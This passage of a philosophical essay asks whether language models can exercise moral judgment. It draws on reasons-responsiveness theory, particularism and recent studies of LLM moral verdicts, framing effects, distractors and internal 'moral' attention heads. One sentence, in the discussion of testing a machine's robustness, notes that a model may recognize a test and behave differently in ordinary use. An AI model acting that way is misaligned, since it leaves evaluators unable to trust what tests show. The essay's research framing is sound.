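None of this refutes Mikhail. The size principle ranks rules that a learner can already formulate, and a child without the concepts of an agent, an intention and a cause couldn't formulate an act-based rule. The principle also assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the rule's violations. All of this is inductive bias in Mitchell's sense. The two camps disagree about how much of it is innate and how much is special to morality, but both need a learner who has some bias before seeing the examples.

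### Ribbons on an island

Partington and colleagues measured one such bias more directly. They showed 480 adults an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. They then decided whether ribbon-wearers from the other group, and a visitor to the island, were breaking it too.

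Suppose the four came from a group that made up 20% of the island. If the rule applied only to that group, all four violators would have to belong to it. If it applied to everybody, the chance of getting four from that group would be about (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, treating each pick as independent. The same calculation gives much weaker evidence when the group is large:

| Sampled group's share of the island | Odds in favor of a narrow rule | Answers that limited the rule to that group |
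|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 54% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 45% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 43% |

The last column leaves out the 12% of answers that fitted no clear pattern. When the island had only one group, just 19% of answers limited the rule to that group.

The adults moved in the statistically correct direction, but not nearly far enough. Partington and colleagues also compared people with a statistical model that initially treated the two rules as equally likely, and found that people inferred a rule for everyone more often than the model did. In a second study, with 120 children, those aged seven and eight took the size of the group into account, while those aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless. So people seem to favor narrow rules about what counts as a violation and broad rules about who has to obey.

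Wearing a ribbon is not a moral matter, though, and the participants were working out somebody else's rule. *Learning social rules* argues that narrow generalization is sensible for arbitrary rules, but that people can also ask what a rule is for and improve it. A law that lets only men vote looks hard to defend once someone asks what it is for, because any purpose that fits men but not women seems as arbitrary as one that separates people with odd birthdays from people with even ones.

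May has a related worry about the theory Nichols builds on such findings in *Rational rules*. In most of its examples, the learner's evidence is what parents or society treat as a violation, and this may be a poor guide to ethics. May contrasts learning from such evidence with the rapid change in American attitudes toward gay people. Many people loved and respected a child or friend who later came out, and then couldn't reconcile this with rejecting other gay people. May thinks this kind of learning looks very different from statistical inference about the scope of a rule.

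### A learned rule and a larger number of lives

*Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) describes an experiment in which 130 adults learned a rule that none of them could have known beforehand. In each round, kidnappers held two groups of hostages, and the participant could save only one group. The screen showed each group as the face of a die, with human figures inside the spots. Both groups had the same number of people, but on one die they were in fewer spots. Some participants received the feedback "correct" when they saved the group with fewer spots, and others when they saved the group with more. A control group received no feedback. After 30 rounds, everyone did 20 more without feedback.

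Both rules were easy to learn, and participants kept following them after the feedback stopped. Even the control group favored the die with more spots, choosing it 67% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues measure a machine's bias by this kind of departure from an even split.

The researchers then repeated the learning rounds with 240 new participants, but in the last 20 rounds one group of hostages was larger than the other. These were new cases for someone who had learned to save the group with more spots. Both "choose more spots" and "choose more spots unless the other group has more people" fitted all 30 earlier rounds.

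When the larger group had fewer spots, participants who had learned to choose more spots still saved it 66% of the time on average, compared with 89% for the control group and 96% for participants who had learned to choose fewer spots. Those who had learned to choose more spots varied a lot, and the ones who had learned this rule best were the least likely to save the larger group.

Most of the choices therefore reflected what people already thought about saving lives, although 30 rounds of feedback on a pointless rule had some effect. Participants may also have treated the rule as part of a game rather than as a moral rule. By contrast, the language models in the Deep Value Benchmark mostly followed the surface feature, but the comparison is loose because the models were predicting another person's choices.

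### Railton on ethical learning

Railton disputes the premise that children have little evidence to learn from. Infants hear a great deal of speech and spend months watching the people around them. They form expectations and adjust them when something surprises them. By nine months they can work out someone's goal from her behavior, and by the end of their first year they have begun to tell intentional actions from unintentional ones. Railton thinks this kind of learning makes an innate module for language unnecessary, and probably one for ethics too.

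He suggests that infants need only a modest set of "priors", mainly curiosity and a default trust in their own faculties and in other people. An infant who refused to trust her senses until she had evidence that they were reliable would never get any, because the evidence would have to come through her senses. An infant who trusted nobody would miss the experiences that teach her whom to trust. This initial trust becomes more selective as she learns.

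Children evaluate what adults tell them rather than simply absorbing it. Railton cites research in which three- and four-year-olds from a range of cultures questioned rules they considered harmful or unfair, even when the rules came from someone in authority, and gave the harm or unfairness as their reason. He also admits a less admirable tendency, which is that infants come to favor what is familiar and later the people they see as their own group.

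For adults, Railton draws on informal polls of students in his ethics lectures. In the standard "trolley problem", about 80% say that one should divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of five. About 75% say that one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists explain the difference by an emotional reaction to using one's muscles to kill someone at close range. Railton tested this with two cases that involve only a gesture:

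- **Beckon:** someone lures a large man onto the track by beckoning to him from a distance. The trolley hits him and stops before it reaches the five. Between 60% and 70% of students say that one should not do this.
- **Wave:** someone waves the five workers off the track, but another worker sees the gesture too, steps onto the track and dies. Between 70% and 90% say that one should do this.

Railton then asked how the students' trust in a roommate would change if they learned that the roommate had done each of these things. Most said they would trust the roommate less after the footbridge case, and they answered much the same way about beckoning. Students usually said that diverting the trolley or waving would not change their trust. Railton hypothesizes that people simulate a case using what they have learned about agents and situations, and ask themselves what sort of person would do such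 a thing. The polls can't rule out the reverse, that students distrust the roommate because they already think the act was wrong. But they make the muscular-force explanation less plausible.

Railton thinks machines might learn ethics in a similar way, by observing people and working with them. He doubts that programmers could simply write down the principles, partly because applying a principle takes understanding that the principle doesn't contain. One of his examples is knowing when the conditions behind a promise have changed so much that it no longer binds. He takes AI research as a sign that a large body of experience can support nuanced judgments of new cases without a deductive system of rules. In his view, a machine would not need human feelings for this if it could model people's states of mind and give their goals some weight.

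This account fits the version of the analogy that compares the trained model with the judge. Curiosity and trust help a child build the understanding she later uses to judge, but they are not themselves verdicts. They also can't be all of her bias. A curious and trusting child who knew only the promise record would still have four rules to choose from, so what Railton calls "ample learning capacity" must include further leanings about which features matter.

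### When learning and answering happen together

In-context learning makes it harder to separate the bias from the answer. Suppose somebody pastes the promise record into a chatbot's prompt and then asks about the son. The model generalizes from the examples and answers the question in a single process, so its tendencies to generalize one way rather than another are active while it processes the son's case. This seems to give new support to the idea that a bias could be a kind of judgment.

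We can write the model's answer as *F*(*E*, *c*), where *E* is the set of examples in the prompt and *c* is the case. Holding *E* fixed and varying *c* gives a function that assigns a verdict to each case, and this function is what the model has learned from the prompt. Varying *E* as well shows how the model learns. *F* is a trained model with respect to its original training, but its tendencies are an inductive bias with respect to the prompt.

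So the distinction holds only relative to a particular set of examples. The claim that a bias can't take account of the case also needs qualifying, because a model that processes the examples and the case together could treat the broken promise as decisive when the case concerns a deathbed and the harm as decisive when it concerns a knife. Someone might reasonably call this a bias that responds to cases, but the response comes from *F*, which is a trained model, so the two versions of the analogy no longer differ much here.

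### Verdicts that change the judge

In *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) propose that people judge an act wrong much as they sort things to pack in a suitcase. A frequent traveler sorts quickly because she has had practice. Likewise, each time someone classes a kind of behavior as wrong, she gets better at it, until it becomes automatic. Similar classifications can merge, so that "hitting people is wrong" and "kicking people is wrong" become a general view about harming people. McHugh and colleagues think the result is a large collection of learned examples, though it may look like a set of principles.

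On this theory, a person who reaches a verdict on the son also learns from it for her next case. A network with fixed weights doesn't learn from its verdicts in this way, although in a long conversation its earlier answers stay in the prompt and can influence later ones. Learning and judging are still distinct even for a person, because we can ask whether the neighbor was right about the son without asking how the verdict changed her.

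The effect could still be a problem for human judgment over time, because an unchecked verdict may strengthen the habit behind it. In the first hostage experiment, the control group's preferences in the first 30 rounds correlated strongly (0.88) with their preferences in the last 20. Repetition could explain this, but so could a preference they had from the start. If repetition explains it, these participants have something in common with McDowell's second pupil, who suspects that habit has taken over from reason.

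But McHugh and colleagues think classification depends on context, so they don't regard it as blind habit. In an experiment by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, people were quicker to confirm that basketballs float after reading about someone using one when a boat sank than after reading about a well-worn one. They presumably knew all along that basketballs float, but only the sentence about the sinking boat made that fact relevant. McDowell's judge needs something like this to see which fact matters.

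### Whether the bias does the judging after all

If two networks learn from the same record and give different verdicts about the son, their biases must explain the difference. This does not by itself show that the bias makes the judgment and the trained model only outputs it.

The same argument would apply to people. Suppose two neighbors learned the same lessons about promises and know the same facts about the son, but one grew up with a grandmother who tended the family graves every Sunday. That upbringing may fully explain why she condemns him and the other neighbor doesn't, but she still made the judgment herself, perhaps by noticing that his mother could no longer hold him to his word.

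This reply works only if something in the judge or the model takes account of the case. Two models could read descriptions of cases in ordinary words and both fit the promise record perfectly. One has stored the past cases word for word and answers "wrong" to any description it hasn't stored. The other checks whether a promise was broken. Both answer "wrong" in the son's case, but the first would also answer "wrong" if a man returned a library book. We wouldn't call the first model's answers judgment, because its bias settles every new case in advance.

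The other model's bias explains why it checks for broken promises, but its verdict also depends on whether it finds one. That makes it a better candidate for a judge, though perhaps not by much. If the mother had released her son from his promise, a model that checked only whether he kept it would still give a verdict against him.

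## Responsiveness to moral reasons

The neighbor withdrew her verdict when she heard about the mother's release, which a model that checks only for a broken promise would not do. Many philosophers who write about moral responsibility think people are responsible only for conduct that depends on reasons in the right way, so this difference has been worked out in some detail. The most influential account is Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

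### Recognizing a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza call the process that leads to an action its mechanism, and they ask what that process would have led to if the person had had a good enough reason to do something else. They distinguish receptivity, the capacity to recognize reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to choose and act according to those reasons. Someone who can't see why a promise matters lacks receptivity in that respect, while someone who sees why it matters but doesn't keep it has a problem with reactivity.

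*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* uses a shoplifter to explain how reliably an agent must recognize and act on reasons to be morally responsible. A mechanism is strongly reasons-responsive if the agent would recognize and act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise whenever there was one. This condition is too strict, because a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist, but steals anyway, would fail it, and we still hold him responsible. Weak responsiveness requires only one possible scenario in which the agent recognizes such a reason and acts on it. That is too weak, because it would include a shoplifter who would put the goods back only if a teenager in the café next door happened to be reading a particular novel, and he hardly seems to be in control of what he does.

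Fischer and Ravizza therefore settle on a moderate form, which is stricter about how the agent recognizes reasons than about how she reacts to them. She must recognize reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to an observer who knows her values and beliefs. They imagine someone finding this pattern by interviewing her about actual and hypothetical cases. She needs to react to a sufficient reason in only one possible scenario.

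*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) gives an example of someone who recognizes reasons inconsistently. Eric counts a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but he wouldn't count $1,001 or $5,000 as one. He doesn't seem to have grasped why the price matters. Delphi's answers were inconsistent in the same way, approving of killing one person to save 100 others but not to save 101.

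The low standard for reactivity is controversial. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes Fred, whose fear of going outside is so severe that he hasn't left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would have left if the house had been on fire, so he is weakly reactive. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home, though they would not blame him. They hold that "reactivity is all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to others. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) disputes this, arguing that psychopathy suggests receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two sub-systems. If one sub-system can fail in people while another works, a model that responds to the number of lives at stake may still be unable to respond to facts about promises.

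Coates and Swenson add that responsiveness comes in degrees. Marcia breaks a promise to pick up a friend at the airport because she is depressed and can hardly get off the couch. Thomas breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a movie he has already seen many times. Either would have gone out to collect a million dollars, but Marcia's circumstances would have to change much more than Thomas's before she would go, so she is less responsive and less to blame.

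These conditions all concern responsibility, which involves more than judgment. A chatbot asked for a verdict on the son mainly has to recognize the reasons, so receptivity matters most. Reactivity becomes important when a model also acts, for example by sending messages on someone's behalf. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that current reasoning models are already weakly reasons-responsive. That is plausible, but weak responsiveness is a low standard, since the shoplifter who would stop only for a teenager with the right novel also meets it.

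### Conforming, responding and taking something as a reason

Suppose the mother did release her son, so he did nothing wrong. A rubber stamp that prints "permissible" on every case would give the correct verdict. That verdict conforms to the reasons, but it would have been the same without them. A model responds to the release if it prints "permissible" because the description mentions the release, and would otherwise have printed "wrong". The neighbor also takes the release as a reason, which means she regards it as counting in the son's favor.

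One case is enough to check whether a verdict conforms to the reasons, and a series of cases can show whether it responds to them. Finding out whether a judge takes anything as a reason is much harder. For example, the numbers McDowell's second pupil writes have stopped striking him as correct, but his teacher can't tell this from the numbers.

Much of the disagreement about moral machines concerns this last condition. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One thinks a sufficiently complex system could have everything moral agency requires. The other holds that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons rather than in accordance with them. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) takes the skeptical side and denies that language models are bearers of moral judgment.

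In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) takes a position between the two. Gudmunsen argues that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons without being conscious, because we competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing which nonhuman creatures are conscious. But such systems, Gudmunsen argues, usually defer to the moral views of others and so lack the autonomy that agency requires. On this view, a model could respond correctly to the mother's release and still not be a moral agent, because the moral judgment behind the response would belong to the people it learned from.

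### Changing one detail of the promise case

To test for responsiveness, someone asks for a verdict on the son, changes one detail, and asks again in a fresh conversation.

| Change to the case | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|
| His mother released him the day before she died | move toward "permissible" |
| She released him, but she was delirious and took him for a stranger | move back toward "wrong" |
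| He was busy because his own child was seriously ill | move toward "permissible", perhaps not all the way |
| The story says "gave his word" instead of "promised" | stay the same |
| The question lists "permissible" before "wrong" | stay the same |
| He owned a green coat | stay the same |

The network with two weights can't pass this test. It has inputs for a broken promise and for harm but none for a release, so its score for the son would not change. It has no input for the green coat either, so the coat would not affect the score. The rubber stamp would also pass every row in which the verdict should stay the same. A verdict that stays the same under irrelevant changes is therefore evidence of judgment only if it also changes when something relevant does.

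The test's designer has to decide which details are relevant, and particularists deny that a fixed list could settle this. The coat, for example, would matter if the son had promised his mother to give it away. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that researchers have no general method for identifying the morally relevant features of a situation. As a result, existing tests cover only the features their designers thought of. A model that noticed a relevant fact the designer had missed would be marked wrong.

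### Whether a machine would need a moral code

In 2015 the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that no machine could pass as a moral judge, however well it did on such tests. They were writing about autonomous weapons, and they wanted an objection that better engineering could not remove. One of their arguments goes like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
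2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

They support the first premise by picturing robots as following step-by-step instructions from their designers. They also cite Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge in human decisions. For the second premise they rely on McDowell and Dancy, and they point out that many philosophers who do believe in principles agree that applying them takes judgment. They don't say what judgment consists of. Judgment might require consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts until they fit together, but they think a programmed machine could have none of these.

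John Danaher, a legal scholar who writes about technology, replies that the first premise doesn't account for machine learning. A programmer can give a machine a large set of sample cases and a statistical procedure for generalizing from them, without stating any moral principle. Danaher also mentions that the workings of a human brain might be copied onto a computer. He argues only that both premises are too uncertain to support a conclusion about what machines can never do, and doesn't claim that either method will succeed.

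Guarini's network and Delphi both illustrate the reply, since nobody wrote down the principles by which they classify cases. Someone could object that a trained model is itself a code, because it consists of a finite list of numbers and instructions for multiplying them. But this broadens "codifiable" to cover any finite procedure. The first premise is then true of every digital machine, but the second loses its support, because McDowell and Dancy deny only that a person could state moral knowledge as a set of rules. If "codifiable" covers only principles that a person could state, the second premise is plausible, but trained networks are counterexamples to the reasoning behind the first. The argument therefore fails with either meaning, and particularism is less of an obstacle to machine judgment than it looks.

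### Whether a machine could act for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have another argument, which would apply even to a machine that always did the right thing:

1. To act for a reason, an agent must take some consideration as a reason.
2. This requires an attitude toward the consideration. On T. M. Scanlon's account, it is something like a belief that the consideration counts in favor of the act. On Mark Schroeder's, the consideration strikes the agent as salient, so that she finds herself thinking about it.
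3. A machine cannot have either attitude.
4. So a machine never acts for the right reasons, even when it does what they support.
5. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons, so there is a serious moral objection to leaving these decisions to machines.

Purves and his co-authors compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules of war but cannot appreciate moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose. But Danaher considers a human soldier who picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a weapon that does so 5% of the time. Purves and his co-authors accept that a large enough advantage of this kind could outweigh their objection.

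The argument depends most on its third premise, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) give reasons to doubt in *Artificial Persons*. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that persons have a capacity to understand and apply principles of justice and to act from them, "and not merely in accordance with" them. Rawls was contrasting committed citizens with people who obey fair rules only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that the important difference is how robust the commitment is, and that feelings are irrelevant. On this view, a citizen acts from the principles if she would keep to them even when breaking them would serve her interests.

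A machine could meet that standard, and it would be easier to test than a person. Researchers could put a system in the majority in a vote, then in the minority, and see whether it favors the same rules in both positions. They could also look inside it to find which premises affected its conclusion. However, a model may recognize a test and behave differently in ordinary use. People can't prove their motives either, and Kant thought we can't be certain even of our own.

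Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe current systems fully have this moral capacity, and they doubt that a language model on its own ever will. They do think the leading models already show "considerable normative competence". These models can explain the major moral theories well enough to pass a graduate examination, pick out the relevant features of new cases, and govern their behavior by long documents that describe values as well as rules. But in a study they cite, people rated models' moral reasoning as human-level or better when the important features of a case were clear, and below human level when they were not. McDowell's judge needs to be good at the unclear cases, where nobody has pointed out what matters.

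Robustness does not fully replace what Purves and his co-authors asked for. If the sociopathic soldier would obey the rules of war in every possible circumstance, he would be fully robust, but they would still say that he doesn't act for the right reasons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can set this objection aside because they want an account of persons that citizens with different theories of mind could all accept, but McDowell can't, since he thinks a judge must see her answer as correct. Still, robustness has the advantage that someone could check for it.

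Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, proposes a different condition, that a moral judge must be able to step back from anything she wants or intends and ask whether it would be right. Sparks argues that a system trained to predict people's moral verdicts cannot question its own goal in this way, and that it would keep applying the opinions imperfect people held at a particular time. A chatbot can easily produce the sentence "But would it be right?", so a useful test would have to check whether asking the question ever changes what the chatbot does.

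### How far verdicts move

Researchers have begun to run the kind of test that the table describes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers then made small changes to the descriptions:

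- A consequentialist version spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, for example "to prevent greater loss of life".
- An emotional version describes the suffering vividly, with details such as terrified screams.
- A relational version replaces strangers with people close to the agent, so that the hostages become "your family".

They put these to 22 language models, 60 times per scenario, using three wordings of the question and both orders of the two options, and averaged the results to remove the effects of wording and order. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all of them became more willing to break it when the description changed, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules closely in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, and letting models reason before answering made little difference.

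A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts of a similar size:

| Change to the description | Shift among people toward breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Relational | 12.2 points |
| Emotional | 10.5 points |
| Consequentialist | 8.3 points |

Most models reacted most strongly to the consequentialist version, which had the smallest effect on people. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas also didn't necessarily shift their judgments in the same way. One small model agreed with people on only 35% of the scenarios, but its shifts matched theirs more closely than most models' did.

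It is hard to tell how much of this movement is a response to reasons. Making the hostages your family adds a new fact, which many people think gives you a special reason to save them. But the consequentialist version often only states a benefit that a careful reader could have inferred from the original, and screams make suffering more vivid without necessarily making it worse, so a perfect judge might not have changed their judgment at all in those cases. All three changes also favored breaking the rule. Because the experiment included no changes that favored following it, the results could also come from a model that becomes more permissive whenever a description gets more dramatic.

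The wording may also change which moral outlook a model adopts. According to a recent proposal for evaluating moral competence, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. A phrase about preventing greater loss of life sounds utilitarian, and a model might continue in that style without weighing any moral reasons.

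In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether details that should make no difference affect models' moral choices. They collected 60 "moral distractors", half short texts and half pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The set excluded anything extreme, such as a death in the family, because it could excuse someone from ordinary duties. In the main experiment, a model read the distractor, then the word "Later", and then a moral choice.

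Even in easy choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, more than 30 percentage points less likely on average to choose the moral action. But pleasant and neutral texts also lowered its score, so much of the drop seems to come from having any extra text. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the models' scores in these easy cases by a little over 10 points at most.

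Shaw and colleagues also asked the models to judge other people's conduct. After reading unpleasant texts, another small model, Qwen3 4B, was over 20 points more likely to call an everyday act wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four models, was less affected. Unpleasant texts made it significantly less likely to choose the moral action in the easy cases, but had no significant effect on its verdicts about everyday acts or personal disputes from Reddit. The other three models have only three or four billion parameters each, so the largest effects are weak evidence about the best current systems.

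### The human standard

Morally irrelevant influences affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Other experiments found links between disgusting stimuli and disapproval of gay marriage. Philosophers called situationists infer from such findings that stable character explains much less of our conduct than we assume, though critics question both the experiments and the inference.

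Wording affects people too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants how to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options described how many people would be saved, 72% chose to save 200 for certain over a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Only 22% chose the certain outcome when the same options described how many would die. The order of cases also matters, as people are less willing to divert the runaway trolley if they have just considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it.

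No human would qualify as a judge if any sensitivity to irrelevant details were disqualifying. Fischer and Ravizza's moderate condition avoids this result, because a pattern of recognition can include lapses and still make sense overall. A fair comparison of people and models would give both the same cases with the same distractors. Shaw and colleagues instead compare their models with earlier experiments on people, which used different tasks, so the effect sizes are hard to compare. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the leading models are already more consistent across framings than typical human subjects.

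More consistency isn't always better, however. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that they reason in almost the same way about very different dilemmas, which is unusual in people. If a judge pays attention to each case, their reasoning should presumably vary more.

### Listing considerations and using them

Researchers also disagree about how well models reason when a case contains many considerations. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a list written by philosophers of points that a good analysis should cover. An automated judge checks a model's answer against the list. Even strong models covered only about 60% to 75% of the points.

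Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison was unfair because the philosophers listed what matters, while the models wrote essays, and a good essay leaves things out. When Zhu and Lazar asked models for lists too, those from three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points on a sample of 100 cases. In another 100 cases, chosen to favor the philosophers, points made only by the 11 models tested outnumbered points made only by the philosophers by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule that the points should be general. Rewriting those lists to follow the rule raised the models' original scores by 18 points on average.

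These results make it hard to argue that models simply overlook what matters. But small models did nearly as well as large ones at writing lists. Llama 3.2 3B captured 81% of the philosophers' points, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, so it could apparently name most of the relevant considerations in a dilemma. Yet its choices dropped by more than 30 points when an unpleasant text came first, and a description of a bad smell could affect whether it chose to help an injured person.

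Kierans and colleagues warn of this gap when they distinguish mentioning a consideration from incorporating it into one's reasoning. They also separate predicting what people value from applying a principle to a case, which tests often conflate. A model may be able to do the first but not the second, and it may apply a principle correctly while disagreeing with most people. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that writing a list displays knowledge, whereas writing an essay also requires the ability to organize it. In the promise case, a model that lists "whether his mother released him" among the relevant points has shown that it knows releases can matter, but only a change in its verdict would show that this release affected its answer.

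### Looking for moral machinery inside a model

Evidence can come from a model's internals as well as its behavior. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked inside 14 models with public weights and 1 to 14 billion parameters to find out whether they have components specifically for moral judgment.

The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words. In a moral pair, one version is morally better, such as comforting a crying child instead of mocking one. Other pairs differ by another standard, such as prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. The last group of pairs doesn't concern anyone's conduct. Five people rated the pairs without knowing which group each belonged to, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs that the raters mostly agreed on. The models completed each phrase, sometimes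 after the words "is morally" and sometimes after only "is".

The researchers focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. They copied a head's output from one version of a pair into the other and measured how far the answer moved. The ten heads in each model that seemed most important for moral answers were just as important for verdicts about rudeness or imprudence. With the word "morally" in the prompt, these heads accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without it, their share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (0.90).

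The models do use these heads to evaluate conduct. On 400 longer scenarios from another benchmark, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between a model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. The models could also distinguish the standards. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, each model chose the same standard as the raters 81% to 92% of the time. But this information had only a small effect on the models' moral verdicts.

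So these models seem to use largely the same components to judge a theft as to judge a rude remark. That isn't evidence against their responding to moral reasons, since psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate faculty for morality. The more worrying result concerns another kind of component, the "features" into which researchers often break down a model's internal activity. Each feature is supposed to stand for something recognizable, but the ones that had looked moral in these models responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to what the phrase containing it was about.

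The models needed these heads even when the prompt didn't contain "morally", so the heads don't just detect that word. But they may respond to something simpler than a reason. A model could get many of the short pairs right by whether words like "comforting" and "mocking" sound pleasant. The same heads also responded when something good or bad happened to a person and there was no act to judge, which would fit a general sense of good and bad better than an understanding of why an act is wrong.

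### Telling a reason from a cue

A cue is something that usually accompanies a reason but doesn't itself support the verdict. The word "released" is a good cue that a promise no longer binds. A model that had learned only to excuse people when this word appears would pass the simplest version of the promise test, much as the models in the Deep Value Benchmark could predict a user's past choices from a surface feature. To find out whether such a model responds to the word or to the fact of release, a tester needs cases where only one of them is present.

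She could have the mother release her son without using the word "release," by saying, "Never mind the visits, look after your children." She could also use the word in stories where the mother doesn't release him, such as one where the hospital releases the mother on Tuesday and another where the mother tells her son that she will never release him. A model that follows the word would condemn the son in the first story and excuse him in the other two. The delirious mother is a harder test, because she says all the right words but her release doesn't count while she is delirious.

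Language models are trained on so much text that their training data may include versions of all these stories. A test could avoid this problem by using an invented practice. Suppose that on some island a person who makes a promise hands over a stone, and the other person releases them from the promise by giving the stone back. A model's training data is unlikely to connect stones with broken promises. If the tester explains the practice once, a model that has learned what a release does should excuse an islander who breaks his promise after being given his stone back, but not one who breaks it after stealing the stone.

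If researchers found the internal activity that represents the release, they could also suppress it and ask for the verdict again. The verdict should then go against the son, and against other people who had been released from a promise, while verdicts on unrelated cases should stay the same. Liga and colleagues show why such controls matter, because without them the heads in their study would have seemed specific to morality.

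A skeptic can attribute any success to a subtler cue, but each test a model passes makes the supposed cue more complicated. The cue would have to be present in a kind word from a dying mother and in a returned stone, but absent from a delirious speech and a stolen stone. If Dancy is right that other facts can always change how a release counts, the cue would have to change with them. At some point, following such a cue is not usefully different from recognizing a release. The skeptic could still say that the model doesn't regard the release as counting in the son's favor, but then no change in the model's verdicts could prove her wrong, and she would have the same difficulty with the neighbor.

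## The ability to justify a verdict

According to the argument against the analogy, a judge can justify her verdicts. When someone asks the neighbor to justify condemning the son, the request could mean any of three things:

- Something really does support her verdict, whether or not anybody has thought of it.
- She can say what supports it.
- What she says is what actually led her to the verdict.

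Suppose the neighbor condemns the son mainly because he once backed his car into her fence, but gives as her reason that he broke a promise to a woman who could never hold him to it. The broken promise may support her verdict, but it isn't the main reason she reached it. If she mentioned the fence instead, her explanation would be accurate but wouldn't justify the verdict. Her husband might condemn the son because of the broken promise and be unable to state that reason.

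Even the mildest of these demands is too strict to apply to every verdict, because good judges make mistakes. It is more reasonable to ask that a judge's verdicts usually have support, and not by luck. Responsiveness to reasons provides roughly this. Whether a judge must also be able to state her reasons, and state them accurately, is more controversial.

### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly's *Moral Worth* begins with Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who does the right thing without earning our admiration. She sews clothes for the poor and lets tramps eat soup in her kitchen, but Flaubert calls her charity excessive. Arpaly also discusses a nearly opposite case, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who seems to deserve credit although he thinks he is doing wrong.

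Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is wrong. When he has the chance to turn Jim in, he finds that he can't. He lies to the men hunting for runaways and decides afterward that he was too weak to do his duty. On Arpaly's reading, Huck can't turn Jim in because he has come to see him as a person through the time they have spent together. He acts for a good moral reason that he couldn't explain to anyone.

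Some philosophers reject this reading. One objection is that Huck may be blameless for not believing he should help Jim, but this doesn't mean he deserves praise. He may also have helped Jim only because he liked him, in which case he might have turned in a stranger with an equally good claim to his help. We can't tell from the novel whether he would have.

Huck also doesn't meet McDowell's standard. McDowell's kind person may lack the word "kind", but she sees her act as the thing to do, whereas Huck thinks he shouldn't be doing what he does. If someone had asked him for a verdict on helping runaway slaves, he would have given the wrong one. So the example supports the idea that a person can be sensitive to a reason he cannot state, but Huck's sensitivity shows in his actions. The example is less help in defending a chatbot that only gives verdicts, since a chatbot with Huck's opinions would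 give wrong verdicts.

### Where reasons run out

Suppose the neighbor can state her reason, which is that the son gave his word to someone who couldn't hold him to it. A friend asks why that matters. The neighbor answers that people who can't protect their own interests depend on others to keep their word. The friend keeps asking why, and before long the neighbor has no further reason to give.

Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that justification comes to an end. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, he compares this to digging until he hits bedrock and his spade turns. He is then inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." If a judge had to justify every reason she gave, nobody could be a judge. A model that runs out of reasons after three or four questions is no worse off than the neighbor in this respect.

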